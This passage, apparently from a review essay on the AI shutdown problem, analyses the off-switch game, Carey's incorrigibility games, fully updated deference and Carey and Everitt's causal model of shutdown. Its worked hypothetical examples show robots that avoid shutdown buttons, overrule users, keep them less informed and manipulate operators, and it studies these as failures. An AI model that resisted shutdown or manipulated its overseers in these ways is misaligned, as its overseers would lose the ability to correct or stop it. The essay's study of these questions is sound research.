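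In one example, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether its code suits the old version ("legacy") or the new one ("modern"). All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these payoffs:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
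| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. A user with version 1.0 expects (3 − 5) / 2 = −1 from running the code, so she refuses. A user with version 2.0 expects (−1 + 5) / 2 = 2, so she approves. The average payoff over the four combinations is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

Suppose the assistant runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code, while the user answers as before. The average payoff is then (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 7/4, the best the two can do. The whole improvement comes from legacy code on version 1.0, which the user would have refused because she could not tell it from the modern code that crashes her computer. Her lack of information has the same effect as a tendency to refuse good actions, and gives the assistant the same reason to bypass her.

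Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant has no useful information that the human lacks, as in the original off-switch game, then in some optimal plan it always defers. They also prove that if the human has no useful information that the assistant lacks, then in some optimal plan the assistant never defers. The second result is worrying for very capable systems, which might know nearly everything relevant that their supervisors do.

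Telling the user more helps in the file example. If the assistant could tell her which code it had, it could always ask. She would then approve only the two good combinations, and the average payoff would be (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that can report everything it has seen can always defer without loss. If instead the human can report everything she has seen, the assistant never needs to defer.

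Giving the user some of the missing information can make the assistant defer to her less. Consider a variant with three versions of the operating system, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. If the user knows only the first digit, the assistant always asks her before running code. If she knows the full number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking and ask only about the other. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the better-informed user makes fewer decisions. Under this plan, she can infer from being asked which type of code the assistant has.

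More communication can also reduce deference. Garber and colleagues construct games where the assistant can make one of three observations. If it can't send messages, it always defers. With two messages, one optimal plan is to use them to distinguish two rare, high-stakes observations and to act without asking on the third. With three messages, it can again always defer. With the payoffs they give, always deferring does equally well in the two-message case, but slightly increasing one payoff breaks the tie, so their general claim still holds.

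These plans require close coordination, and finding the best one is computationally hard in general. Garber and colleagues therefore also consider a human who infers nothing from the fact that the assistant asks her a question. The assistant can still ask a better-informed human fewer questions, but giving her more information can now even lower the payoff. An assistant that could choose what she sees might then have a reason to keep her less informed.

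The assistant bypasses the user only when doing so raises their shared payoff. Garber and colleagues argue that people might still object, because the payoff may not capture everything they want. The paper leaves open how often such examples arise in practice, but the examples show that giving people more information doesn't automatically make an assistant defer more. The theorem about full communication is more encouraging, but it requires the assistant to convey everything relevant that it knows, which could be very difficult if it knows far more than its supervisors.

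### Assumptions about rational choice

Neth argues that the deference theorem requires the robot to learn the human's actual preferences from her answer, as well as to maximise expected utility and update its beliefs in a Bayesian way. If her answers can mislead, deferring to her no longer guarantees that the robot learns her preferences.

Suppose the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 and Alice's answer is misleading 2% of the time. Booking without asking is worth 40, and deferring is worth 39.68. Hearing her answer while keeping the power to decide is also worth 40, because the assistant would book whatever she said. If she refused, it would be 84% sure that she disliked the hotel, but she would dislike it only a little, and the small chance that she would love it makes booking the better choice. The assistant would therefore overrule her even though it satisfies every condition of Good's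 theorem on the value of information.

Designers might try to prevent this by making the robot certain that people never send misleading signals. Neth doubts this would always be feasible, and points out that such a robot would do badly at any task that requires understanding people accurately, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy. Better microphones would not remove the problem, because people mislead others for strategic reasons and deceive themselves about what they want.

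A robot may refuse to defer if the human's answer takes effect automatically, because the answer could be wrong. When the robot instead decides for itself after hearing the answer, it may still refuse to listen if it is an agent that sometimes avoids information. Neth notes that agents can do this if they use ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones, focus on the worst outcomes, or doubt that they will update their beliefs correctly.

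It is less clear that these failures would make a robot resist shutdown. Suppose the hotel assistant cares only about the worst case and Alice sometimes errs. Asking could lead to a booking worth −40, while doing nothing is always worth 0, so the assistant switches itself off instead of deferring to Alice. The danger is greater when inaction could lead to a disaster, because such an agent might then act without asking. Misleading answers threaten the off-switch result more directly, since they affect an ordinary expected-utility maximiser.

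Neth sees a dilemma in choosing assumptions. Strong assumptions make it possible to prove that a robot will defer, but real systems may not satisfy them. Weaker assumptions cover more systems but don't guarantee deference.

### Overruling a poor decision-maker

Supporters of the game approach can reply that a good robot should sometimes overrule people. Milli and colleagues say that a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch to manual driving by accident.

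If the robot's beliefs are correct, the reply is right almost by definition. When Alice errs 40% of the time, the first hotel assistant gives her an expected value of 10 by booking without asking and only 7.6 by deferring, so she loses 2.4 per booking if it must always ask. The loss is much smaller when people are reliable. In the second hotel example, where Alice's answer is misleading 2% of the time, she would lose 0.32 out of 40 under the same rule.

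The conclusion that follows from the examples with children is too weak to support the reply. A designer can keep the switch away from toddlers without letting the car judge whether its owner is competent. The five desiderata concern orders from the programmers, so they don't require a car to obey every passenger. A designer who decides in advance who controls the switch relies on facts that people can check, such as a passenger's age, while the robot in the off-switch game relies on its own estimates of the benefit, the harm and the chance of human error for every decision.

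Neth says overruling Alice can look reasonable if the robot's prior is reasonable, but very bad if the prior is strange. The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying people's preferences correctly. If people can err, designers have to specify the prior well instead, which is presumably just as hard. Neth's example, adapted from Russell's 2019 book, is a robot with a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the robot is confident enough in the plan and unsure whether people's answers reflect what they want, it goes ahead without asking. Neth adds that even one such failure could be catastrophic if nobody can reverse it.

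The off-switch model accounts for large harms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plan is worth 50 if it goes well and −4,000 if it goes badly, and that the robot correctly puts the chance of failure at 1%. G is then 49.5 and L is 40, so the robot would defer to people who were wrong up to 45% of the time. If it put the chance at 0.01%, it would defer only if they were wrong at most 0.8% of the time. A robot with correct beliefs can therefore be very willing to defer when a disaster is possible, but its willingness depends on the estimated probability of a rare event, for which people may have very little data.

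## When the robot's model of human values is wrong

A robot can judge well when to overrule people only if its designers gave it three things: a sound prior, a list of possible human goals that includes the real one, and an accurate account of how people's behaviour reveals their goals. *Misspecification* is an error in any of these. People need an off switch most when a robot is faulty, so a robot that accepts shutdown only while it is working properly offers them little protection.

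### Learning by the wrong rule

Soares and colleagues raised this problem in 2015, before the off-switch game existed. They considered an agent that is uncertain about its utility function and updates its beliefs as it interacts with people. Such an agent may seem to change its preferences when people object to something. But its programmers also have to write the rule it uses to infer the right behaviour from what it observes, and Soares and colleagues expected the agent to resist any correction of that rule.

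In their example, the rule is to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans. The programmers assume they can express dissatisfaction if the agent does something alarming. The agent has a reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and will switch from one drug to the other if the evidence favours the other. It also has a reason to resist anyone who tries to stop the drugging by turning it off.

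The agent treats protests only as evidence about satisfaction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that most people have a satisfaction of 50 out of 100, a protesting programmer has 20, and anybody on opiates has 95. The agent infers from the protest that this programmer is unusually dissatisfied and would gain a lot from opiates. It can't conclude that satisfaction is the wrong thing to measure, because it has no other standard to judge by.

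Soares and colleagues call the example overly simplistic. An assistance game would probably handle it better, since the robot tries to maximise whatever people's choices show they want, and people who fight off a syringe show that they don't want the drug. But the designers of an assistance game still have to specify which rewards are possible and how choices reveal them. If they get either wrong, the objection applies again.

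### A sign error

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, turned this objection into a series of small games. As in the model of Milli and colleagues, a human recommends actions and the robot decides whether to follow her. But in Carey's games, the robot's version of her reward function may contain an error, and the robot can shut down in some states, called button states. For each game, he asked whether any strategy would give the human a positive expected reward.

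The human's reward depends on a number θ that only she knows and that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The robot can take a risky action worth 2 − 52θ or a safe one worth 1. With probability 0.1, the robot's reward function contains a sign error that makes the risky action appear to be worth 2 + 52θ.

| Action | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky, as the faulty robot values it | 2 | 54 |
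| Safe | 1 | 1 |

The faulty robot prefers the risky action for every value of θ, so it takes that action whatever the human recommends. It has the correct prior over θ, but does not consider that its reward function might be wrong.

The error does harm only when θ is 1, so the human loses 50 in 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of games, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the game has a negative value whatever she does. If she always recommends the best action, games with a working robot are worth 1.5 on average, and the game overall is worth 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.05 × 2 − 2.5 = −1.05.

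Carey then lets the robot shut down, for a reward of 0, before the risky action takes full effect. If the robot decides for itself whether to obey, the game still has a negative value. The faulty robot treats an order to shut down as evidence about θ, but under its reward function, carrying on is better for either value of θ. It can therefore explain the order only as a random mistake, which it assumes the human makes less than 1% of the time.

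This is consistent with the deference theorem, because a robot gains by waiting for the human only if it thinks its action might do harm, and the faulty robot is certain that its action won't.

A hard-coded shutdown solves the problem in this game. The human recommends the safe action and orders a shutdown if the robot starts the risky one anyway. A working robot follows her recommendation and earns 1, while a faulty robot shuts down and earns 0, so the game is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. She can do better by using this strategy only when θ is 1 and recommending the risky action when θ is 0. The game is then worth 1.45, which is 2.5 more than without the button, because the button prevents an expected loss of that size.

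These results depend on the size of the loss. Without a working button, the game would be worth playing if the human's loss from the faulty robot were less than 29 instead of 50. Carey's example therefore shows how a value-learning robot could fail, but not how often real ones would. Rare errors can still matter if the losses are large. If the sign error had a probability of one in a thousand, a loss of about 3,000 would make the game not worth playing.

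The hard-coded shutdown also fails if the robot can avoid the button. The faulty robot knows that people sometimes order a shutdown by mistake, and it can rule this out only by staying away from button states. It expects the risky action to be worth 28 on average, so if it thinks a mistaken order has a 0.3% chance of happening, it would give up as much as 0.003 × 28, or about 0.08, to avoid the button. This is the same calculation the coffee robot makes, and avoiding the button brings the expected loss back to 2.5.

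### Rewards for accepting shutdown

Carey tested whether a reward could make the robot stop avoiding the button. A large reward for shutting down makes the faulty robot obey, but it also makes the working robot shut down. The designers must give both robots the same reward because they don't know which one they have built. The human gets nothing from a shutdown in itself, so the game is worth 0.

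He also tried utility indifference, where the reward for shutdown equals what the robot would expect from carrying on once it had reached the button. If going round the button slightly lowers the robot's expected utility, the robot does not do it, and the human can get 0.9 again. But going round might slightly raise the robot's expected utility on balance, for example if it can use the button's materials or computing power for something else. The robot then always goes round, and the game has a negative value.

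Carey notes that going round the button can also represent a robot removing the parts it uses to shut down. On that reading, this form of indifference also fails to make robots preserve their shutdown function in subagents.

Designers could instead match the shutdown reward to what the robot would get by avoiding shutdown. This would keep the robot exactly indifferent, but its options would often tie, leaving its choice undefined. If the human broke the ties, the robot would defer to her in every button state and whenever its actions could change the chance of shutdown, so there would be little point in giving it autonomy. Carey leaves this problem unsolved. He describes the version he tested as a very naive interpretation of indifference, so his result doesn't rule out more careful corrections such as Holtman's.

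### Errors that testing does not catch

The theorems of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and of Milli and colleagues assume that the robot reaches the correct beliefs given its evidence. A robot with the wrong reward function does not reach those beliefs, and its beliefs may not approach the truth even as it learns more. According to Carey, a wrong prior would cause the same failures with only trivial changes to his games, and a wrong discount rate could cause related failures.

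Milli and colleagues proposed a safeguard against misspecification. The robot obeys for a fixed number of rounds, then checks how well its model predicted the human's orders. If the predictions were accurate, it starts deciding for itself; otherwise, it defers to her permanently.

Carey describes a case where this test fails. In every round, the human orders the better of two actions. An error in the robot's world model makes it treat both as the same action, and whenever it performs that action, it does the worse of the two. The robot still predicts her orders perfectly, so it passes the test and keeps doing the worse action from then on. If the better action was to shut down, the robot would ignore that order permanently.

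Carey thinks some misspecification is realistic. Because exact Bayesian reasoning is intractable, designers will have to use approximations. To avoid misspecification, these would need to be free of bugs and let the robot learn what matters in every future situation where its values might diverge from people's.

### The option of learning first

Carey's faulty robot is certain that carrying on will do no harm. But a robot that is unsure of its goal may also resist shutdown if it expects to resolve its doubts later. Yudkowsky gives a version of this argument in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*. He imagines an AI with three candidate utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, which it considers equally likely. No outcome is nearly optimal for all three. The AI believes that people's behaviour depends on which function is right, and that people would do fairly well by that function if left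 to themselves.

The AI starts acting on U₁ and sees its programmers approach the shutdown button. It concludes that U₁ is wrong and gives U₂ and U₃ a probability of 50% each. It prefers shutting down to the best compromise between them if

0.5 × U₂(compromise) + 0.5 × U₃(compromise) < 0.5 × U₂(v₂) + 0.5 × U₃(v₃),

where v₂ is what people would achieve without the AI if U₂ is right, and v₃ is what they would achieve if U₃ is right.

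Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI achieves 100 by pursuing the right function and 0 by pursuing a wrong one. A compromise achieves 50 under either function, and people achieve 60 without the AI.

| Option | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Continue with U₁ | 0 |
| Switch to U₂ or U₃ | 50 |
| Compromise | 50 |
| Shut down and let people act | 60 |
| Avoid shutdown, learn which function is right, then act | 100 − cost of learning |

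Without the last option, the AI shuts down, even though it could achieve much more than people if it knew the right function. More uncertainty makes it even more willing to shut down. If ten candidates were left and the AI divided its effort equally among them, it would achieve only 10 under the right one, so it would shut down if people could achieve slightly more than that.

The last option changes the result because the AI does better by staying on if it can avoid shutdown and learn which function is right while losing less than 40. Adding more candidate functions won't restore deference unless it also greatly increases the loss from learning.

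The robot therefore has a reason to resist shutdown before it has learned anything more. It only has to expect that it will reach a conclusion and act on it, whatever that conclusion is. A robot that has learned all it can about its target has no further reason to defer, and one that expects to reach that point has less reason to defer now. This problem is called *fully updated deference*.

According to Arbital, designers would undermine the case for deference if they made the AI believe that it can't learn which function is right. The AI was willing to shut down because it thought people's behaviour depended on the right function, and if that is true, it can learn about the function by watching them. If people would instead behave in a way that served both U₂ and U₃ well, the AI could probably serve both even better. If no observation could settle the question, the AI would act on the average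 of the remaining candidates, like any agent that can't learn more about its goal.

Uncertainty makes an agent defer only while it expects to learn more, and it is unclear how long that would last. In *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, michaelcohen (2023) measures what an agent still expects to learn by how poorly it expects its current beliefs to approximate its beliefs a given number of steps later. He says this expected gain falls to zero "pretty fast" as the agent follows its own policy. The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied in a comment that the theorem cited for this describes only the long-run limit, not how fast the gain falls. michaelcohen answered that he believes the total gain over all time is finite, but the post does not prove it.

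### Learning what Alice wants

The same argument applies to the hotel assistant, using arithmetic that does not come from Arbital. If Alice answers wrongly with probability ε, deferring to her is worth 18 − 26ε. Searching her old messages for a certain answer is worth 18 − c, where c is the cost of the search, so learning first is better than deferring whenever

c < 26ε.

If Alice never makes mistakes, the assistant has no reason to pay for this information. If she errs one time in ten, the information is worth up to 2.6. (If she errs so often that the assistant would otherwise book without asking, the most it would pay is 8.)

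Investigating Alice's tastes is worth more to the assistant if what it learns also applies to later trips. Suppose one investigation reveals her tastes for her next 50 bookings, and she errs only 2% of the time. Deferring to her loses 0.52 per booking, so an investigation that lets the assistant avoid relying on her answers is worth 50 × 0.52 = 26.

Learning first may be good for Alice. If she errs one time in ten and the investigation lowers the value by 1, she gets 17 when the assistant learns first and 15.4 when it defers. But suppose the assistant misinterprets her old messages and reaches the wrong conclusion 30% of the time without knowing it. It still calculates an expected value of 17, but Alice gets an average of only 18 − 26 × 0.3 − 1 = 9.2. This is less than she would get if it deferred to her, and less than the 10 she would get if it booked without asking.

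Objecting won't help the user, because the assistant thinks it knows what she wants and thinks she is wrong one time in ten. It stops deferring to her once it has finished learning, whether or not its conclusions are right. She is worse off only if those conclusions are wrong often enough.

### Refusals in a longer game

A robot also has more reason to stay on if the game has many rounds. Suppose the assistant can propose one hotel on each of 100 evenings, and Alice never makes mistakes. On the first evening, it proposes a room above a nightclub and she tells it to switch off. In the one-round game, it would have no reason to disobey. But it has 99 evenings left, and asking her about a different hotel is worth 18 each evening. The assistant therefore stays on, does nothing that evening, and asks again the next day.

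One solution is to let Alice say "wait" when she wants to reject a single hotel. An order to switch off then means that she doesn't expect any later proposal to be worthwhile either, so a robot that trusts her has no reason to stay on. The solution is less reliable if she can make mistakes. If the robot thinks there is a 5% chance that she pressed the wrong button, the expected benefit of staying on is 0.05 × 99 × 18, or about 89. It would obey only if the harm from staying on against a sincere order were more than about 94.

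This assistant waits and asks about something else, which is much less dangerous than booking the room that Alice rejected. But it still disobeys an order to shut down and relies on its own judgement that staying on is harmless.

### Evidence that makes the error worse

Shah accepts that deference will eventually end but doesn't consider this the main problem. In his comments on michaelcohen's post, he gives two other reasons for doubting that uncertainty about utility would make a superintelligent AI safe. First, it is hard to ensure that the AI's possible utility functions include the true one, which he takes to be Carey's point. Second, it is hard to make the AI interpret its observations correctly as evidence about those functions. If both problems were solved, he would be content for the AI to maximise expected utility, even though such an AI, which he calls "aligned but not corrigible",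 would prevent people from shutting it down.

An AI can still misinterpret its observations even if it considers the true utility function possible. Suppose Alice approves good hotels nine times out of ten and bad ones one time in ten, but the assistant's designers swap these figures. An assistant that starts with no opinion about a hotel will be 90% sure it is bad after she approves it once. After three independent approvals, it will be more than 99.8% sure. More evidence makes its belief worse because it misinterprets her answers.

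Her answers alone can't reveal this mistake, because someone who likes a hotel and usually answers correctly gives the same answers as someone who dislikes it and usually answers wrongly. *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* argues more generally that nobody can deduce preferences from observations without assumptions. It concludes that almost the whole problem lies in choosing how to update a prior, and that the prior by itself is of little use.

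Designers would soon notice if an assistant booked every hotel Alice rejected, but they might not notice an error in its model of her preferences that affected only rare plans with very high stakes.

Arbital describes the general problem using two functions. V is what people really want, and T is the goal an AI would have after learning everything it reasonably could. If T differs greatly from V, the AI has the same incentives to resist shutdown as if its designers had given it T directly. It also has a reason to resist changes to how it learns, since a different method would lead to a different T. If T were close to V, people could give the AI its learning method and let it improve itself without needing to correct it.

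michaelcohen is more optimistic than Shah about finding a way to interpret human behaviour, and doubts that it is prohibitively hard. But he adds that the AI would need a good grasp of the true utility function by the time it stopped learning much, and suggests that this may amount to being able to identify the best policy. Shah thinks this asks for too much. A household robot doesn't need to find the optimal cleaning schedule, he says, as long as it cleans the house fairly regularly. Some errors about human preferences are therefore tolerable, which makes it important to know how much harm an error does once an AI acts on it.

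### Russell's replies

Scott Alexander discussed this argument on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), and published a short exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky. He imagines an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. When people try to shut it down, they argue that it should let them because it still doesn't know which colour they like. The AI asks them, learns that their favourite is red, kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

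Russell objected that this AI is certain of a very bad utility function. He said this could happen only if its designers gave it a prior in which people want paperclips in one of three colours and every other goal has zero probability. The AI in an assistance game instead starts with a weak prior and gradually converges. It acts cautiously and asks permission while it can still learn more.

Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops exploring when it no longer expects to find evidence that would resolve its remaining uncertainty, which can happen before it is certain. The AI could also predict this and defend itself in advance. He thinks under any learning rule people currently know how to state, the AI's average goal when it stops exploring would be so far from human values that pursuing it would destroy everything people care about. He doesn't prove this in the exchange, and Russell doesn't provide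 a prior and learning rule that would avoid it.

Russell also considered an AI whose prior excludes the true utility function but includes one that is 0.1% different. If people still got at least 99.9% of the possible value, he said, this would probably be far better than anything they could achieve without help. That is true if the 0.1% refers to the value people lose. But a small error in a utility function can cause a large loss, because a maximiser chooses the option with the highest score, even if that score is a mistake. Suppose an assistant correctly values 999 out of 1,000 hotels at 60 or less, but thinks the last one is worth 100 when it is really worth −40. It will always choose that last hotel, even though it values 99.9% of the hotels correctly.

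In his most direct reply, Russell treats staying on to learn ("do nothing, keep observing") as another action the robot can propose. If this might be harmful, for example because the robot is blocking train tracks, the robot has a reason to let people decide. If it is guaranteed to be harmless, he sees no problem with the robot continuing.

This works if people are rational and the robot thinks they might have a good reason to stop it from observing. It doesn't work for Carey's faulty robot, which treats every order to shut down as a mistake. It is also less convincing when people sometimes err, because the benefits of staying on could outweigh a small risk of harm. A robot that is wrong about what people want may also be wrong about whether observing them is harmless.

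According to Astral Codex Ten, Russell's argument makes sense if people could correct any error in the AI's picture of what they want, and Yudkowsky's makes sense if some errors could not be corrected. This is a good way to distinguish the cases where it is acceptable for an AI to stop deferring to people from those where it is dangerous. But Yudkowsky also claims that a robot with a perfect model would resist shutdown, and the hotel example is consistent with that claim. If Alice sometimes errs and the assistant can learn her preferences easily enough, it does better by overruling her, even if its model of her is correct.

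### Whether a learning rule is progress

Uncertainty may not make the designers' task any easier if they still have to get the learning rule right. In the online discussion *Is CIRL a promising agenda*, a participant quotes the AI researcher Richard Ngo as calling uncertainty "a red herring". Ngo argued that specifying a rule that leads to a good goal is just another way of stating the problem of specifying a good goal. Another participant replies that lasting deference isn't essential, because people want an AI that does good things and not bad things.

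Alexander also wrote that assistance games move the problem up a level, since designers must now get the rules for inferring preferences right the first time. Russell compared this to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number. He said that writing down an algorithm and proving it correct is real progress, even though the algorithm is not the answer.

Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves. But he argued that this simplicity helps only with building an AI that people never need to correct, not one that accepts correction. If the rule is flawed, the AI will pursue whatever it has learned and won't let people edit the rule.

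Russell's analogy also assumes that people can prove the algorithm correct. People can easily check a square root by squaring it, but they have no comparable way to check an AI's final view of what they want. They might discover an error only after the AI had begun to act on it, when they would most need it to accept correction.

Astral Codex Ten raises the practical objection that deep learning, which developers use to train most modern AI systems, offers no natural place to insert uncertainty about human goals. Russell answered that future systems might combine deep learning with methods that are easier to program. If developers can't directly specify an AI's prior and learning rule, they have even less assurance that both are correct.

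A more modest case for assistance games is that robots may keep learning for a long time. In the hotel example, the cost of finding out what Alice wants would then stay above 26ε, so the assistant would keep asking her. Researchers could use this time to understand human preferences better and correct the robot's learning rule. But the cost is likely to fall as robots get better at learning. The robot would also have to accept the correction, and by Arbital's argument it might resist if it expected the new rule to lead it to a different goal.

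MIRI still regards this as an unsolved problem. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reprints material from MIRI's online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that MIRI's researchers wish they had called the shutdown problem the "preference-learning problem". They wanted an AI that could learn preferences from people without removing its own ability to learn, manipulating people into expressing preferences that are easy to satisfy, or working out where its learning would lead and then ignoring people who said they had made a mistake in the process.

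### A shutdown mechanism that survives other errors

Arbital suggests that an AI might accept correction if it believed its conclusions about its goal would be wrong even after it had taken people's objections into account. This belief is unusual, since an agent normally updates on new evidence and then trusts the result. Arbital compares it to "Death in Damascus", a puzzle in which you must choose between two cities and Death, an excellent predictor, has told you that whichever you choose will be the wrong one. Some decision theories can represent this situation, but it isn't clear that any of them would help make an AI corrigible.

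Carey's alternative is a small, simple shutdown module whose code developers could ideally verify rigorously. The module could override the robot's actions, and the robot would have some small incentive to keep it and none to remove, damage or ignore it. All of this should hold even if the robot's reward function, prior or set of available actions is wrong. Carey thinks it is quite feasible to describe such a system within the CIRL framework, but he doesn't construct one. The override would serve the same purpose as the hard-coded shutdown in his games, which helped only until the robot found a way to bypass the button. To prevent that, designers would still need to give the robot the right incentives, which is the problem that Soares and colleagues set out to solve in 2015.

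## Both approaches judged by the same criteria

The two traditions are hard to compare using their own models. The model of Soares and colleagues has no measure of what people want, so it cannot show whether an obedient agent benefits them. The off-switch game has such a measure but leaves out successor agents. In *Human Control*, Carey and Tom Everitt of DeepMind built a model that covers both.

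### A causal model of shutdown

The model has five main variables, and each can affect the next:

- D₁, the agent's first decision
- H, the human's instruction, which is 0 if the human orders a shutdown
- D₂, the agent's second decision
- S, which is 0 if the agent and all its subagents have shut down
- U, the human's utility

For example, a chatbot whose goal is to keep people talking could steer the conversation so that the user never asks to stop (D₁), or open a new chat window after the user closes the old one (D₂). In the model, unlike in the off-switch game, the human can follow any rule when giving instructions.

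Carey and Everitt set 0 as a neutral level of utility and call an agent *beneficial* if the human's expected utility is at least 0. They call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- *Obedience*: if the human orders a shutdown, the agent shuts down with probability 1. This must hold even for orders that the human would not normally give.
- *Vigilance*: the agent ensures that the human orders a shutdown whenever, given what the human can see, shutting down has a higher expected utility than continuing.
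- *Caution*: the human's expected utility from a shutdown is at least 0.

Without the last condition, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. For example, if it took over a power grid and shutting the agent down would cause a blackout, a vigilant human would have no reason to order a shutdown.

Shutdown-instructable agents are always beneficial. When the human would do better with the agent off, vigilance ensures that the human orders a shutdown, and obedience ensures that the agent complies. In every other case, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. The human therefore does at least as well on average as if the agent always shut down, and caution guarantees that always shutting down is worth at least 0 on average.

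This property concerns the agent's behaviour, not its incentives as the five desiderata do. Carey and Everitt see this as an advantage because people can test behaviour without knowing how the agent works inside. But the property allows some manipulation. An agent that cured cancer could also manipulate people into giving it more computing power, as long as they were better off overall.

### Following orders and knowing best

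An agent can also be beneficial without obeying anyone. Carey and Everitt call an agent *shutdown aligned* if it shuts down whenever the human would be better off with it off, regardless of what the human says. One version of their chatbot manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what the user asks, but it still shuts down at the right times because it has worked out what the user wants.

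The difference matters if people change their minds. The AI researcher Alexander Turner proposed testing whether an agent would still leave people at least as well off as a shutdown if their goals were different. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent passes this test, for all changes in goals that leave the human vigilant, if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. The manipulative chatbot fails because, if the user simply wanted it to obey, its behaviour would be worth −1 to them, compared with 0 for a shutdown.

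A robot in an assistance game aims at shutdown alignment, while the desiderata tradition requires something closer to instructability. Carey and Everitt prove that the two can coincide. If a cautious, shutdown-aligned agent controls its own shutdown, does not always shut down and remains uncertain enough about what people want, it has to let them give an informed order and then follow it. This result generalizes the central idea of the off-switch game and has the same weakness, since it no longer applies once the agent has learned enough about what people want.

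### Verdicts on indifference and CIRL

Carey and Everitt find that each earlier design achieves some form of control, but only under strong assumptions.

Utility indifference produces a weaker form of instructability, in which the agent obeys the orders people actually give but might not obey others. Even this holds only if indifference makes the human vigilant, the agent's first action never removes its ability to obey, each instruction always has some chance of being given, and shutdown is never harmful on average. The painting robot violates the second condition when it builds a helper without a stop function.

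Causal indifference, a repair Jessica Taylor described in 2016, gives the shutdown reward a fixed weight, so the agent prepares for a shutdown and avoids building helpers that ignore orders. Carey and Everitt prove that such an agent is fully instructable if obedience is possible and the agent's indifference makes the human vigilant and the agent cautious.

But neither kind of indifference ensures that people are well informed. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, an operator is equally likely to want the agent on or off. The agent gets more of its normal reward if it manipulates the operator, who may then fail to order a shutdown when one is needed. Both indifferent agents manipulate the operator, then obey whatever instruction they receive. When the operator wrongly lets the agent continue, the result is worth −4, and the average over all cases is −1/4. Indifference removes the agent's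 incentive to change the instruction, but here the agent manipulates the operator to get more of its normal reward.

CIRL is shutdown aligned if the robot knows the human's values and everything the human has observed, controls its own shutdown, and works for someone who never orders an unnecessary shutdown. Another example shows what can happen when the robot is wrong about how people communicate. An operator wants action 0, 1 or 2, with equal probability, and names the action they want unless the robot manipulates them, in which case they name the next number, with 0 following 2. The payoffs slightly favor manipulation, so the best policy, worth more than 2/3, is to manipulate the operator and decode the answer by adding 2 modulo 3. For example, an operator who wants 1 says "2", and the robot adds 2 to get 4, which is 1 modulo 3.

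Suppose the manipulated operator actually names the previous number. (According to the example's text, this operator always reports accurately, but the caption and solution fit a shift in the other direction.) An operator who wants 1 says "0", and the robot chooses 2. The robot gets every case wrong, so the expected utility is −2/3. A robot that never manipulated the operator and did what they asked would get 2/3 with either operator. The CIRL robot gives up this reliable result for a small expected gain that depends on whether its model of people is correct.

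Carey and Everitt also propose an algorithm that maximises any chosen reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution. It is instructable by definition, but checking vigilance and caution requires the human's true utility function. They acknowledge that designers who had this function could simply tell the agent to maximise it. Their definition therefore specifies the desired behaviour precisely but does not yet give designers a way to achieve it.

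### The desiderata and the human's benefit

The table applies the five desiderata and the test of expected benefit to four agents. The "indifferent agent" is the 2015 design, and the assistance robots play the off-switch game or close variants of it.

| Criterion | Fixed-goal maximiser | Indifferent agent | Assistance robot, correct beliefs | Assistance robot, wrong beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
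| Shuts down when told | No | Yes | If people are reliable enough | Not reliably |
| Does not prevent the order | No | Partly | If people are reliable enough | Not reliably |
| Does not cause the order | Usually | Partly | May switch itself off | May switch itself off by mistake |
| Builds only obedient successors | No | No | Not in the one-round game | Not in the one-round game |
| Otherwise pursues the normal goal | Yes | Yes, as if no press will come | Yes, if the goal is the human's utility | Pursues a mistaken version |
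| Human's expected benefit | Depends on the goal | Can be negative | At least as good as being off | Can be negative |

The painting robot illustrates the fixed-goal column. If a shutdown is worth 0 to the robot, then painting is worth 6, locking the door is worth 9 and spilling paint is worth 0.9, so it has a reason to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed but not to cause a press. If somebody presses the button anyway, the robot gains by ignoring them. It also has nothing to gain from giving its helper a stop function. Whether this behavior is good for the owners depends on whether they want the room painted.

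The verdicts on the desiderata in the indifferent agent's column follow from the theorems and examples of Soares and colleagues. Two entries are marked "partly" because the agent has reason to arrange a shutdown after bad luck and to block one after good luck. The possible negative benefit comes from the example of the manipulated operator.

In the one-round game, the first two desiderata reduce to one choice for the assistance robot, which is whether to wait for the human's decision. If it waits, the human's decision takes effect automatically under the rules of the game, so the robot never has to decide whether to obey. Whether it waits depends on how reliable the human is. The first hotel assistant, for example, stops asking Alice once she errs more than 31% of the time. If the robot instead decides after hearing the order, as in the game of Milli and colleagues, it obeys only when the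 order persuades it that obeying is best.

The ban on causing a shutdown has a counterpart, because the robot can switch itself off. In the example of the hotel worth between −60 and 40, asking Alice is worth 8 − 26ε if she errs with probability ε. This is negative when ε is above about 0.31, so the assistant then switches itself off without asking. That is a failure under a strict reading of the 2015 ban, but it is the best choice for Alice if the assistant's beliefs are correct.

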